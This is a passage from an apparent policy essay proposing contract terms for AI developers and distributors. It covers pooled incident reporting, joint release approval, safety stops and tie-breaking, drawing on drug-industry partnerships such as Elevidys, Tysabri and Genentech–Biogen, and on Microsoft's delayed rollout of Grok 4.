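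Medicines for Europe opposes extending such exchanges to older drugs that many companies sell, partly because companies would pass the same report around and submit it to regulators several times. But pooling can reveal a danger that no company could identify from its own reports. Suppose that each of five drug companies sees three cases of an illness where it would expect one. Each could reasonably blame chance, which would produce at least three cases about 8 percent of the time. Together they have 15 cases where they would expect five, and chance would produce at least that many less than once in 4,000 times. Medicines for Europe argues that combining five large databases would reveal a danger only if one of them had already revealed it, but this example shows that the claim is not true in general. It also argues that pooling might hide a danger, which can happen when a fault is confined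 to one company's product. AI companies should therefore pool their incident reports but record which product each one came from.

Deadlines for exchanging reports depend on how serious the harm is. In *Pharmacovigilance Agreements*, Singer, Pileggi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 378 agreements from 18 drug companies. For fatal or life-threatening reactions in clinical trials, 79 percent of the agreements that gave a deadline required the companies to exchange reports on day four or five. For other serious reactions in trials, about 70 percent set a deadline of eight to ten days. Practice varied more for drugs already on the market. The survey is good evidence of what large companies agree to, but not of how often they meet the deadlines or whether faster exchange protects patients. Exelixis and Ipsen also promised to tell each other within 48 hours about unexpected events that might affect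 safety and recruitment in their studies.

Exelixis and Ipsen's joint development committee sets up a safety subcommittee, which receives every safety report at the same time as Exelixis. Exelixis therefore cannot decide which of Ipsen's reports the subcommittee sees. Exelixis writes the periodic summaries of the drug's safety, and both companies must approve them before they go to regulators.

EMA's draft recommends regular audits or other controls to check that a partner is keeping its promises. The company must also appoint a qualified person responsible for drug safety, who should be able to trigger an audit and get information from the database at any time. An AI company could give its safety chief the same rights, so that checking the partner would not depend on executives who want to protect the relationship.

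These agreements are slow to negotiate. *Negotiating Your Way Through the Vigilance Agreement Maze* (Corbel-Ecalard, Kilgour-Christie and colleagues, 2023) describes how a group of drug companies tried to speed up the process. No regulator provides a standard template, and companies often use different words for the same thing. The group began with more than 300 terms and reduced them to 30 shared definitions. AI partners would face the same trouble with words such as "incident", "version" and "deployment", and would do better to define them before a dispute arises.

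### What AI partners should disclose

| Subject | Drug practice | Equivalent duty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Partners exchange study plans and preliminary and final data | The developer discloses all safety tests on the exact version under review, including failed ones; the distributor does the same for its product |
| Incidents | One database, with deadlines based on severity | One register for all products that use the model; serious incidents within 24 hours and others within ten days |
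| Usage data | Periodic safety summaries that both companies approve | Monthly figures on how many people use the model, for what purposes, and how often safeguards block a request |
| Access to the model | Audits and access to the safety database | The committee's testers can question the exact version under review and inspect the test records |

The developer should keep the incident register because only it deals with every distributor of its model. To prevent the developer from hiding a report, distributors should send each one to the committee's members at the same time, as Ipsen does with its safety reports. The 24-hour deadline is a matter of judgment, but four or five days seems too long for a product that can reach millions of people in a day. Even a ten-day deadline would have brought the complaint of November 23, 2022 from India to OpenAI about two months before Bing Chat's launch,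 provided that Microsoft's support staff had recognized it as an incident. They might not have, which is another reason to define the term and train people to use it.

Incident reports are hard to interpret without usage data. Fifty reports of dangerous advice would be alarming among 10,000 conversations and much less so among 100 million. Distributors can usually provide totals without revealing customers' names or prompts. But investigators will sometimes need the text of a conversation to understand what went wrong, so customer contracts should permit sharing it.

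AI partners also cannot rely on complaints as much as drug companies can, because a customer who gets help with a cyberattack, unlike a patient who falls ill, has a strong reason not to report it. The distributor therefore needs to look for misuse as well as pass on reports, especially if the developer does not see the prompts, as with Claude Fable 5.2 on Amazon Bedrock.

### Protecting trade secrets

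A developer may reasonably fear that a distributor will use safety data to improve a competing model. Exelixis and Ipsen dealt with a similar problem by restricting use of the data rather than access to them. If one company pays for a study alone, the other may use the results as needed for regulatory duties, including safety reporting, but may not use them to develop or sell the drug unless it pays under the contract. An AI contract could likewise let a distributor use the developer's test results to conduct the review and protect users, but not to train its own models.

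That restriction is harder to enforce in AI. A drug company that relies on its partner's study to win approval has to cite it to a regulator, whereas an engineer can use an idea from a competitor's test report without leaving a trace. Limiting what the developer has to disclose is safer. Reviewers need to know what a model can do, which tests it failed and how well its safeguards work. They can usually judge a release without the weights, the training data or the details of the training method. Competition law also restricts what rivals may share.

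Test questions are harder to share, because a distributor that sees them can check their quality but could also train its own model to answer them. An outside tester bound to secrecy could examine the questions and report only on their quality. Microsoft's framework already provides for outside evaluators, who sometimes review Microsoft's own tests and sometimes test the model themselves through an API, which lets them query it without holding the weights. Direct testing gives a committee better evidence, because the evaluators do not have to trust the company's choice of tests.

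Sometimes the companies can avoid disclosing a secret. To apply the one-third rule, a distributor could tell the developer how much computing power it used for fine-tuning, and the developer could say only whether that exceeded a third of what it used to train the original model. An auditor could check the answer without giving the distributor the developer's figure.

The contract should list the required evidence, and the review period should start only when the committee has all of it. A developer that withheld anything on the list would then delay its own release. A fixed list also protects the developer, because a distributor that competes with it could not hold up a model by repeatedly asking for more evidence. If a new kind of danger appeared, the companies could add a test for it, but the distributor would have to explain which risk the extra information would help to assess.

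## Consent to release and the power to stop

Once a joint review body has the evidence on a proposed release, its approval rule determines which mistakes it makes. The contract can let either company release the model on its own, let one company decide for both, or require both to consent. Reviewers sometimes approve an unsafe model or reject a safe one, and a rule that reduces one kind of error usually increases the other.

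### Three approval rules

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, shows how an organization's structure affects these errors. It compares a "polyarchy", in which any one member can approve a project, with a hierarchy, in which every level must approve it. With two companies, a polyarchy lets either release a model, and a hierarchy requires both to consent.

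Let *u* be the probability that a reviewer passes an unsafe model and *s* the probability that it passes a safe one. Assume for now that the two companies' reviewers are equally skilled and make their mistakes independently. If both companies must consent to release, an unsafe model gets through only when both reviewers pass it, which has probability *u* × *u*. If either company can release the model alone, an unsafe model gets through unless both reviewers reject it, so the probability of release is 1 − (1 − *u*)². The same formulas apply to safe models, with *s* in place of *u*.

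Suppose the companies propose 100 releases, 10 of them unsafe, and each reviewer approves 20 percent of the unsafe releases and 90 percent of the safe ones.

| Rule | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models released, of 10 | Safe models blocked, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either company may release | 1 − (1 − *u*)² = 36% | 1 − (1 − *s*)² = 99% | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| One company decides | *u* = 20% | *s* = 90% | 2 | 9 |
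| Both must consent | *u*² = 4% | *s*² = 81% | 0.4 | 17.1 |

Moving from one reviewer to joint consent prevents 1.6 unsafe releases and blocks 8.1 more safe ones, as does moving from "either may release" to one reviewer. Each change is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than about five times as much harm as a blocked safe one (8.1 ÷ 1.6). Letting one company decide is therefore never the best rule on errors alone. Joint consent is better above that ratio, and letting either company release is better below it. Having a single decision-maker still takes less work, since only one company has to review the model, and avoids deadlock.

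The companies may judge the ratio of the cost of an unsafe release to the cost of a delay differently from the public. Suppose a delay costs them $10 million, and an unsafe release costs them $30 million in refunds and repairs and costs other people $200 million. If the companies count only their own losses, the ratio is three, and they would prefer to let either company release without the other's consent. If they count everyone's losses, the ratio is 23, which strongly favors joint consent.

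The harm ratio needed to justify joint consent also depends on the share of proposed releases that are unsafe. If only one in 100 were unsafe, an unsafe release would have to do about 56 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Joint consent would therefore be hard to justify for every small update, but much easier to justify for models that reach a capability threshold.

In the example, joint consent blocks 26.7 models, of which 17.1, or nearly two thirds, are safe. Product teams would soon notice that most refusals were mistaken and might stop taking the reviewers seriously. Letting the companies resubmit each blocked model once would help. If the reviewers' mistakes in the second review were independent of those in the first, joint consent would release 0.8 unsafe models and block only 3.2 safe ones, both lower than with a single reviewer. But reviewers who see the same evidence again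 will probably repeat their mistakes, so a resubmission should have to include new tests or a change to the model.

Adding reviewers is another way to reduce both errors. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how large a committee should be and how much consensus it should require when each evaluation costs money. Three reviewers as good as those in the example, with two votes needed for release, would release about 1.0 unsafe model and block about 2.5 safe ones. Two companies could get this benefit only if they found a third reviewer who did not share their mistakes.

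### When reviewers share mistakes

The assumption that the two companies err independently matters a great deal. If their errors on unsafe models have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both pass an unsafe model is:

*u*² + ρ*u*(1 − *u*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the joint pass rate for unsafe models rises from 0.04 to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, so joint consent releases 1.2 of the 10 unsafe models instead of 0.4. If the errors on safe models stay independent, the second reviewer still blocks 8.1 more safe models but now stops only 0.8 more unsafe ones. Adding that reviewer is then justified only if releasing an unsafe model is at least about ten times as harmful as blocking a safe one, double the previous threshold. With a correlation of one, the second reviewer would catch no unsafe models that the first had missed.

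The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but the judgments of an AI developer and its distributor are likely to be correlated to some degree. Both companies may rely on the same tests, most of which the developer ran, and both earn money from the release. The members of the Deployment Safety Board presumably read the same documents, so if those documents left out a danger, members from both companies would have missed it.

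The companies' reviews would be more independent if they divided the tests of the model and the finished product between them. Each could also record its verdict before learning its partner's, so that more confident or senior reviewers do not sway the others. The companies could then discuss their reasons, which may reveal that one knows something the other does not.

### The unilateralist's curse

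A rule that lets either company release on its own gets worse as more companies gain that power. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which each member can take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on its own judgment, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have released them, but only one person had to expect little harm for it to happen.

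In their model, each member estimates the action's value with a random error. Suppose the true value of releasing an AI model is one standard deviation of that error below zero, so the release would do net harm. A single company has about a 16 percent chance of mistakenly judging the release worthwhile. The chance that at least one company makes this mistake is 29 percent with two companies and about 50 percent with four.

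This happens even if every company is unbiased and cares only about the common good, so choosing a responsible partner does not solve the problem. A developer that gives the weights to five distributors and keeps no right to stop them depends on the judgment of the most optimistic one. If each of the five passed 20 percent of unsafe models, as in the earlier example, at least one would release any given unsafe model 67 percent of the time.

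The curse also works in reverse. If any member can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group will reject too many good proposals. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council's permanent members as an example. If five distributors each had a veto, and each independently passed 90 percent of safe models, they would block 41 percent of them. Joint consent is therefore workable for two companies but works less well as more are added. A developer with many distributors might let each refuse the model for its own customers, and give a veto over the whole release only to the one or two that help test it.

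The simplest remedy is for the members to share their evidence and reasoning, though they may still disagree afterwards. They can also adjust their standards to allow for the curse. In one version of the model, a member of a group of two should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and a member of a group of four only if its estimate exceeds one standard deviation. By symmetry, a company with a veto should ignore slight doubts when its partner is satisfied. Ignoring slight doubts is less suitable for AI releases, because the calculation counts a missed benefit and an equal harm as equally bad, while some harms from a model may be irreversible.

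Members can also defer to a majority vote, which comes close to the best possible result in the model. Two companies that disagree have no majority, but the question of who should have a vote still applies to them. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a project to cool the climate when one of them intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that the other four might reasonably exclude that nation from the vote. Similarly, a distributor should have a vote on a developer's releases only if it accepts the committee's decisions about its own.

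Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the consensus. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this as a concession that the historical record does not support them. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess of unilateral action did good. The second reply does not help much with AI releases, since companies that profit from releasing a model are unlikely to be too reluctant. The objection is stronger when applied to people who reveal a danger, so a rule requiring joint consent to release a model should not extend that requirement to warnings.

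### The default outcome

The default outcome can matter as much as the vote. Suppose a committee of two companies acts only when both agree. If a model stays unreleased until the committee approves it, both companies must consent to a release, and on average 0.4 of the 10 unsafe models are released. If a model is released unless the committee blocks it, either company can secure the release by declining to block it, and the average rises to 3.6, even though the members, their votes and their judgments are the same.

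A contract's promise of "unanimous decisions" is little evidence of safety unless the contract also states what happens when members disagree, miss a meeting or run out of time. A company can exploit that default outcome by staying away from meetings or by answering questions slowly. The company that wants a release has a reason to answer slowly if the release goes ahead automatically after ten days, and a competitor has the same reason if the release waits indefinitely.

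The default should therefore depend on the danger. Minor updates can go ahead unless the partner asks for a review, but a new model that reaches a capability threshold should wait. In cases between these, a contract could allow a small, closely monitored release while the committee continues its review, provided both companies have already agreed on how many people may use the model.

Release reverses the default, because customers then have the product and it stays on sale until someone withdraws it. If withdrawal requires a joint decision, either company can keep a dangerous model available by withholding its vote. A committee with strict rules for launches can therefore be very permissive after release.

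### A safety stop for each company

A safety stop is one company's right to halt a release or withdraw a product for safety reasons without the other's consent. If each company has one, the model stays available only while both are willing to offer it, so the requirement of joint consent continues after the launch.

Giving each company the power to stop a deployment alone suits AI partnerships because each sees evidence that the other lacks. Whichever learns of a danger can act immediately, without first convincing its partner. Stopping is also usually easier to reverse than releasing, because a host can switch a model back on within hours, but nobody can take back instructions that a user has already copied.

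The main objection is that a company could use its power to stop a model for commercial advantage. Imagine that a distributor halts its partner's model on Friday, citing a vague worry about safety, when it plans to launch its own competing model on Monday. If the partner earns $5 million a day from the model, a two-week stop would cost it $70 million, and some of its customers might never return. Merely threatening a stop might also win the distributor a better price in an unrelated negotiation.

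Even honest companies would sometimes stop a safe model by mistake. If two companies each had a 2 percent chance of doing so in any month, independently of each other, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year would be about 38 percent.

Three restrictions would make the power harder to abuse:

- **Written reasons.** The company using the stop would have to describe the danger, supply its evidence and state what would allow the model to return. A pretext is harder to maintain in writing, especially if the company's engineers have to sign it.
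- **Time limits.** A company could stop a model for perhaps three days on its own suspicion, and for two more weeks if it supplied test results or incident reports.
- **Equal treatment.** A company that stopped its partner's model for failing a test would have to run the same test on its own competing products and withdraw any that did as badly.

Equal treatment is probably the best deterrent, since it makes a false alarm expensive for the company that raises it. But it doesn't deter a company that has no similar product, and the companies may disagree about whether products with different safeguards are comparable. With time limits, a model might return automatically while the danger remains. The contract should therefore send the dispute to whoever has the final say when the limit expires, and keep the model offline in the meantime if the evidence points to severe harm.

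A distributor would still be able to close its own sales channel under these measures, as it normally can at any time. The contract needs the most careful drafting for stops that affect the other company's customers.

### Elevidys: two companies, separate territories

Drug companies have had to make such decisions in public. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The American company Sarepta Therapeutics developed it and sells it in the United States. The Swiss company Roche paid $1.15 billion upfront in 2019 for the right to sell it elsewhere, according to BioSpace's *Following Sarepta’s Lead, Roche Suspends Elevidys Shipments to Some Ex-US Countries*. The two companies manage the clinical trials jointly.

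In March 2025, Sarepta reported that a patient had died of acute liver failure after treatment. AABB's *Sarepta Pauses European DMD Gene Therapy Trials After Patient Death* (2025) reports that on April 3 an independent committee monitoring the trial data advised continuing without changes, but European authorities asked for a pause. Several trials in Europe stopped as a result. After a second death, the companies made a series of decisions that differed by country and type of patient.

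| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 15 | Sarepta and Roche | They stopped treating patients who could no longer walk |
| July 18 | The US regulator, the FDA | It asked Sarepta to stop all US shipments, and Sarepta refused |
| July 21 | Sarepta | It announced a pause in all US shipments from the end of the next day |
| July 22–23 | Roche | It paused new orders in countries that rely on the FDA's approval, but kept supplying Brazil and Japan |
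| Late July | Roche | It extended the pause to all its territories |
| July 28 | The FDA | It recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk |

The June decision stopped treatment only for patients who had lost the ability to walk. Both patients who died were in this group, and about 140 such patients had received the treatment, according to Roche (2025). About 760 patients who could walk had received it, and none had died from it. If the risk had been the same in both groups, the chance that both deaths would fall in the smaller one was only about 2 percent. Older patients are also heavier and receive larger doses, which some specialists think may be harder on the liver. So there was good reason to stop treating one group and continue treating the other. An AI company could similarly withdraw a risky feature, or close access for one group of users, and leave the rest of the product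 running.

The FDA's request in July was broader. It came after the death of a third patient, who had a different muscular disease and had received an experimental Sarepta therapy that shares a delivery component with Elevidys. *FDA Wants Elevidys Off the Market. Sarepta Said No* (Myshko, 2025) reports that Sarepta refused because it saw "no new or changed safety signals" in patients who could walk. The company gave way three days later. Sales would have continued by default, because the formal process for forcing a drug off the market can take months or years, but companies almost always comply with FDA requests like this one, according to the Associated Press' *Sarepta shares slide again as drugmaker bows to FDA pressure*.

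Sarepta's pause did not bind Roche. BioPharma Dive reported that when Roche began its own partial pause, it was still trying to understand why the FDA had asked for one, and it confirmed that shipments to Brazil and Japan would continue. For several days, a patient's access to the same drug therefore depended on which company supplied it and which regulator the patient's country followed. Roche stopped everywhere only after talking to the other health authorities, according to its letter to patient groups (Roche, 2025).

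Different decisions in different countries are easier to defend for a drug, which a doctor gives to one patient at a time, than for an AI model. If a model can help someone write malware, a developer gains little by withdrawing it in one country while a distributor still sells it in another. An AI contract should therefore require a company that uses its safety stop to notify the other immediately, with written reasons, and should state whether the other must stop too. Without those reasons, the other company cannot judge whether its own customers are in danger. Roche's uncertainty about the FDA's reasons shows why they matter even when nobody suspects a commercial motive.

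The July pause also shows that a broad stop can be brief. One analyst expected the US pause to last three to six months, but within a week the FDA recommended ending it for patients who could walk. The June restriction had more lasting effects. In November 2025, the FDA limited its approval to patients who could walk and required a prominent warning about liver damage. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) reported revenue of $401 million for the second quarter of 2026, down from $611 million a year earlier, mainly because of the narrower approval. A good stop gives the companies a way to earn permission to restart. Sarepta has begun a trial of about 25 patients who cannot walk, to test whether an additional drug makes the treatment safer, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Announces Initiation of Screening and Enrollment for ENDEAVOR Cohort 8* (2026).

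The case is limited evidence for safety stops. Each company halted sales in its own territory, so the case does not show whether either could have halted sales in the other's.

### Tysabri: a joint withdrawal

Twenty years earlier, the American company Biogen Idec and its Irish partner Elan together withdrew Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug. The FDA had approved it on November 23, 2004. It was one of the companies' most promising products, with sales of nearly $10 million in its first month, according to FDAnews' *Biogen Idec, Elan Pull MS Drug Tysabri From Market* (2005). On February 18, 2005, Biogen Idec gave the FDA preliminary information about two trial patients. One had died of a rare brain disease, progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), and doctors suspected that the other had it.

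Ten days later, Biogen Idec and Elan (2005) announced that they were voluntarily suspending sales of Tysabri. They also stopped giving it to patients in all clinical trials. Both patients had taken Tysabri with Avonex, another multiple sclerosis drug, for more than two years, so the companies could have argued for withdrawing only the combination. They suspended Tysabri entirely instead, and the FDA publicly supported the decision.

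The decision cut Biogen Idec's share price by 42.6 percent and Elan's by 70.3 percent, BioWorld reported. The companies then reviewed about 3,000 patients from their trials and found a third case, in a patient who had died in 2003 after doctors diagnosed a brain tumor. That patient had never taken Avonex, so withdrawing only the combination would have left other patients exposed to the same danger.

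The withdrawal of Tysabri is good evidence that two partners can stop selling a valuable product after very few cases of harm. It is weaker evidence about how contracts work when partners disagree, because these companies agreed. Besides concern for patients, they had legal reasons to stop, since continuing to sell the drug after learning of a death would have exposed them to lawsuits and FDA action. An AI company might face much less legal pressure to withdraw a model.

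The fall in the share prices suggests why each partner should still have its own power to stop a release. Elan lost a much larger share of its value, and so had more to gain from waiting for another test result. If withdrawing the drug had required both companies' consent and Elan had hesitated, patients would have kept receiving it while the partners argued. With its own power to stop, Biogen Idec could have acted first.

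After the safety review, the companies applied to return Tysabri to the market, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review, and the FDA allowed it back in 2006 with strict monitoring. Because the companies had stopped both trials and sales, they could examine former patients for signs of the disease before anyone else received a dose. An AI developer would learn more from a stop if its distributor kept its records of how customers had used the model.

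### Grok 4 on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft, as a distributor of AI models, used a milder version of the same power in 2025. GeekWire reported, when the first Grok models arrived on Microsoft's Azure cloud, that Microsoft hosts and bills for these models, which are made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Microsoft therefore controls when its customers can use them. It launched Grok 3 in May with a two-week free preview. xAI released Grok 4 in July, days after its chatbot praised Hitler on the social network X.

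Microsoft had been preparing to offer Grok 4 but slowed down, according to unnamed sources quoted in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025). Its staff spent July trying to make the model misbehave, and one source called some of the early reports "very ugly". Microsoft then planned a private preview for a handful of customers. A company spokesperson declined to comment.

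Later events support much of this account. Microsoft opened the model to all its Azure customers on September 29, and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* confirms that a private preview came first. Microsoft's announcement, *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* (2025), describes a month of safety work with xAI and a series of tests, and says that Microsoft's content filter will be on by default. Microsoft did not publicly confirm the "very ugly" results or say that it had delayed the launch because of them.

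The delay of nearly three months seems to have had some effect, since customers received the model after more testing and with an extra filter. The delay also shows how a distributor can get a developer's attention without a joint committee. xAI had a reason to cooperate with the tests because Microsoft's customers were valuable to it.

Safety is the more likely explanation, since the chatbot's behavior gave Microsoft an obvious reason for caution and hosting more developers' models was part of its strategy. But an outsider cannot easily rule out a commercial motive. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, a competitor of xAI, and Musk was suing both Microsoft and OpenAI. Warren notes that Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's new models on the day of their release. xAI would not have had to guess at the motive if Microsoft had given it written reasons and put OpenAI's next model through the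 same tests.

Microsoft's caution also applied only to Azure, since xAI had already released Grok 4 itself. To keep the model off the market, Microsoft would have needed a right to stop xAI's own release. xAI would have been reckless to give that right to OpenAI's largest partner without strict limits on its use.

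## Breaking a tie

When two companies must both approve a release, or a model's return after a safety stop, they need a way to settle disagreements. Drug alliances usually send disputes from the joint committee to senior executives, and then to the two chief executives. If the chief executives cannot agree, the contract either gives one company the final say or sends the question to an outsider.

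### From the committee to the chief executives

Alnylam, an American company that develops gene-silencing drugs, licensed a group of them to The Medicines Company in February 2013. Their *License and Collaboration Agreement* (2013) gives each company one vote on the joint steering committee, and at least one member from each must be a vice president or above. Alnylam chairs the committee through the first human trials and The Medicines Company chairs it afterwards, but the chair has no extra vote. If a dispute lasts longer than a set number of days, it goes to the two chief executives, who have a second period to settle it.

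The companies blacked out what happens after that. But a later paragraph limits how The Medicines Company may use "its final decision-making authority", so it must have had the final say on at least some questions.

Xencor and Boehringer Ingelheim's *Collaboration Agreement* (2012) shows how two companies can break a tie. Boehringer, a German drug company, agreed to work out how to manufacture an antibody that Xencor had designed and to supply enough of it for early trials. A company that wants a meeting of the steering committee has to describe the dispute in writing and propose a solution. Each company has one vote, and unresolved disputes go to the chief executives. If they can't agree, Xencor's chief executive decides any question about the drug or the process for making it, but not questions about Boehringer's factory or production schedule.

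The Xencor contract is less clear about whether that decision ends the matter. It calls the decision "final and binding", but it also keeps each company's right to seek arbitration on anything the two chief executives did not settle by agreement. Boehringer could argue that it can therefore challenge a decision Xencor's chief executive made alone. If an AI contract used the same wording, the companies might still be arguing after a model's launch about whether the decision to release it was final.

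Chief executives can often settle a dispute that a committee cannot, because they can offer concessions in other parts of the companies' relationship. This is useful when the companies disagree about the size of a trial, but risky in a safety dispute, because a developer's chief executive might accept a weaker test in return for cheaper computing power. Chief executives also know less about the evidence than the specialists who disagreed, and each will probably rely on a summary from their own staff. It would help if the specialists first wrote a joint statement listing the facts they agreed on and the facts they disputed.

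### Limits on the final say

The two drug alliance contracts place five main limits on the company with the final say. Most of these limits would be useful in an AI partnership.

| Limit on the company with the final say | Where it appears | Effect on an AI partnership |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot give its partner new duties or unagreed costs | Both contracts | A developer could not make the distributor build a new safety filter at its own expense |
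| It cannot rewrite the contract or the committee's role | Both contracts, in different words | Neither company could declare a release exempt from review |
| It cannot excuse itself from its own duties | Alnylam and The Medicines Company | A distributor could not release itself from reporting incidents |
| It cannot make its partner break the law or a contract with someone else | Alnylam and The Medicines Company | A partner could refuse to help with an unlawful release |
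| It must consider its partner's position in good faith | Xencor and Boehringer Ingelheim | A developer would have to consider the distributor's test results before overruling it |

A clause like Alnylam's would have helped in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. People at OpenAI seem to have decided among themselves whether the model needed a joint review, and the clause would have barred even a company with the final say from narrowing the committee's responsibilities in this way.

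The duty of good faith is the weakest of the five, because a company can easily say that it considered an objection and rejected it. Law Insider's *Common use of Decision Making Clause in Contracts* reproduces a slightly more specific clause between the drug companies Reata and Kyowa Kirin, which requires the company with the final say to consider its partner's concerns about the risk of a serious adverse effect. Requiring a written answer to each concern would make the duty easier to enforce, because an arbitrator could see whether the company had addressed the evidence.

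These limits mainly protect a company from its partner's demands and do little for the public. A developer could use its final say to release a dangerous model without giving the distributor a new duty, raising the distributor's costs or changing the contract. An AI contract therefore also needs to prevent either company from using its final say to override a safety objection that its partner has supported with evidence. This would leave the companies deadlocked on the most serious questions, so they would need an outsider to decide them.

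### Genentech and Biogen Idec

Partners can dispute what a final say covers even when it is carefully limited. Genentech and IDEC's *Amended and Restated Collaboration Agreement* (2003) concerned the cancer drug Rituxan and newer antibodies with the same target. Development plans needed unanimous approval from a committee with three members from each company. For the newer antibodies, Genentech had the final say over how to carry out an approved plan, but it could not exceed the plan's annual budget, give IDEC work that the committee had not approved, or materially amend the plan.

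IDEC merged with Biogen later in 2003 to form Biogen Idec, which demanded arbitration in June 2006. The main question was whether the committee had to approve a separate plan for each disease. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Biogen Says Panel Backs Genentech Partnership* reported in June 2009 that the arbitrators had decided it did. Without unanimous approval, Genentech could not develop the newer antibodies further for cancer or for two neurological diseases, one of them a form of multiple sclerosis. It could continue its trials in rheumatoid arthritis and lupus, according to Technology Networks' *Biogen Idec Announces Conclusion of Arbitration with Genentech*. This account comes from the winning side, but it specifies which programs the ruling stopped.

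The ruling is good evidence that a joint committee's veto can bind a much more powerful partner, at least when the contract states plainly that approval must be unanimous. It also shows that parties can easily dispute where a plan ends and its execution begins. AI companies would have the same difficulty if their contract required joint approval for a release but let the distributor decide how to carry it out. The distributor could describe a launch to a new group of users as part of a release the committee had already approved.

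Another clause in the contract would be dangerous in AI. If the committee did not approve a clinical trial within 30 days, Genentech could generally run it at its own expense, and IDEC had to repay part of the cost if the trial met all its main goals. This is a sensible way to settle a disagreement about whether a trial is worth the money, because the more optimistic company takes the financial risk, while a regulator and the doctors running the trial still protect the patients. A developer that released a model at its own expense would take on the commercial risk but leave the public exposed to the risk of harm.

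The companies ended the dispute with a new deal in October 2010, as BioSpace's *Biogen Idec, Inc. (Massachusetts), Roche Holding AG’s Genentech End Dispute Over Rituxan* (2010) reported. Genentech took over development of ocrelizumab, one of the newer antibodies, for multiple sclerosis and agreed to pay all further costs. In return, Biogen Idec received US sales royalties worth roughly as much as its existing 30 percent interest. A later version of the contract gave Genentech the sole right to develop and market the drug.

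In effect, Biogen Idec exchanged its veto for money. Patients may well have benefited, since a mid-stage trial had just gone well and the FDA approved ocrelizumab for multiple sclerosis in 2017. But a company can sell a safety veto in the same way. If a distributor withdrew its objection to a release in return for a larger share of the revenue, the model would be no safer.

### Five ways to settle one dispute

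Suppose a developer wants to launch a model on its own service and in its distributor's products. In tests, the model gave usable help with a cyberattack in 1 percent of attempts. The developer would accept any rate up to 1.5 percent, but the distributor wants a limit of 0.5 percent, which would take two more months of training to reach. The committee splits, and the chief executives cannot agree.

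| Tie-breaker | What happens to the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final say divided by subject | The developer launches it on its own service, and the distributor waits | The model reaches the public anyway |
| Final say for the developer | It launches | The company with the most to gain from the launch decides |
| Final say for the distributor | It waits | A distributor with a competing model can delay a rival |
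| Neutral member | It depends on the evidence; the neutral member can also propose another limit | The neutral member has to be both expert and independent |
| Final-offer arbitration | The arbitrator has to choose 0.5 or 1.5 percent | The right limit may be neither |

Drug companies often divide the final say by subject. A contract between the French company Bioprojet and its American partner Harmony Biosciences gives each company control over what it knows best and prevents either from neglecting the product without the other's consent. Harmony has the deciding vote on its sales plan and the drug's label. No clinical study can go ahead without Bioprojet's vote unless a regulator requires it, and Harmony cannot cut its spending on sales unless Bioprojet agrees.

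An AI model is hard to separate from the products built on it. When Microsoft limited the length of Bing Chat's conversations, it changed the product to control a fault in the model. If the developer had the final say over the model and the distributor over the product, each could have claimed the right to make that decision. Dividing authority by subject works better for questions that affect only one company's customers, such as the wording of a warning.

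One clause in Law Insider's *JSC Deadlocks Clause Samples* lets the company that leads on a subject decide minor matters and sends critical ones to a higher committee. The leading company can make an interim decision if the law requires quick action or if delay would seriously harm a product or a company. An AI contract could allow interim decisions to restrict or withdraw a model, but it should not allow them to release one, because a release would be much harder to reverse.

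A company with the final say on every question effectively decides alone, because it gets what it wants whether or not its partner agrees. In the earlier example, giving one company the final say under joint consent would raise the average number of unsafe releases from 0.4 to 2, unless its partner's evidence changed its mind. The second review would still cost money but could no longer block a release.

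Which company has the final say also matters less than whether it can use that power to force a launch or only to block one. The distributor was the cautious company in the cyberattack example, but OpenAI was the cautious one before the launch of Bing Chat, so a rule that always favored the distributor would have delayed the first product and released the second. Companies that insist on a final say could limit it to blocking launches.

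Adding a neutral member to a committee of two allows decisions by a two-vote majority. As in the earlier example, a third reviewer can reduce both kinds of error, but only if they judge independently of the other two. They may find it hard to stay independent if the companies choose and pay them. A reviewer who hopes to be reappointed has a reason to side with each company about half the time, whatever the evidence. A single nonrenewable term would weaken that incentive.

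### Why final-offer arbitration suits prices

In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one proposal and the arbitrator must pick one unchanged. Major League Baseball uses it to settle players' salaries. An arbitrator who tends to split the difference gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. Under the final-offer rule, an extreme proposal is likely to lose, so each side has a reason to be moderate.

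How moderate they become depends on how well they can predict the arbitrator's opinion. Suppose two drug companies disagree about a fee. Comparable deals suggest that the arbitrator will consider $40 million fair, with a standard deviation, σ, of $4 million. If the seller raises its demand by a dollar, it gains that dollar only if it wins, which happens about half the time. But it also becomes slightly more likely to lose the whole gap between the two offers. If the arbitrator's opinion follows a normal distribution and each side wants the best average result, these effects balance when:

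gap between the offers = σ√(2π) ≈ 2.5σ

The offers are therefore roughly $35 million and $45 million, about $10 million apart. Whichever one wins, the fee will be about $5 million from the expected fair price. A mistake only moves money between the two companies, so it harms no one else.

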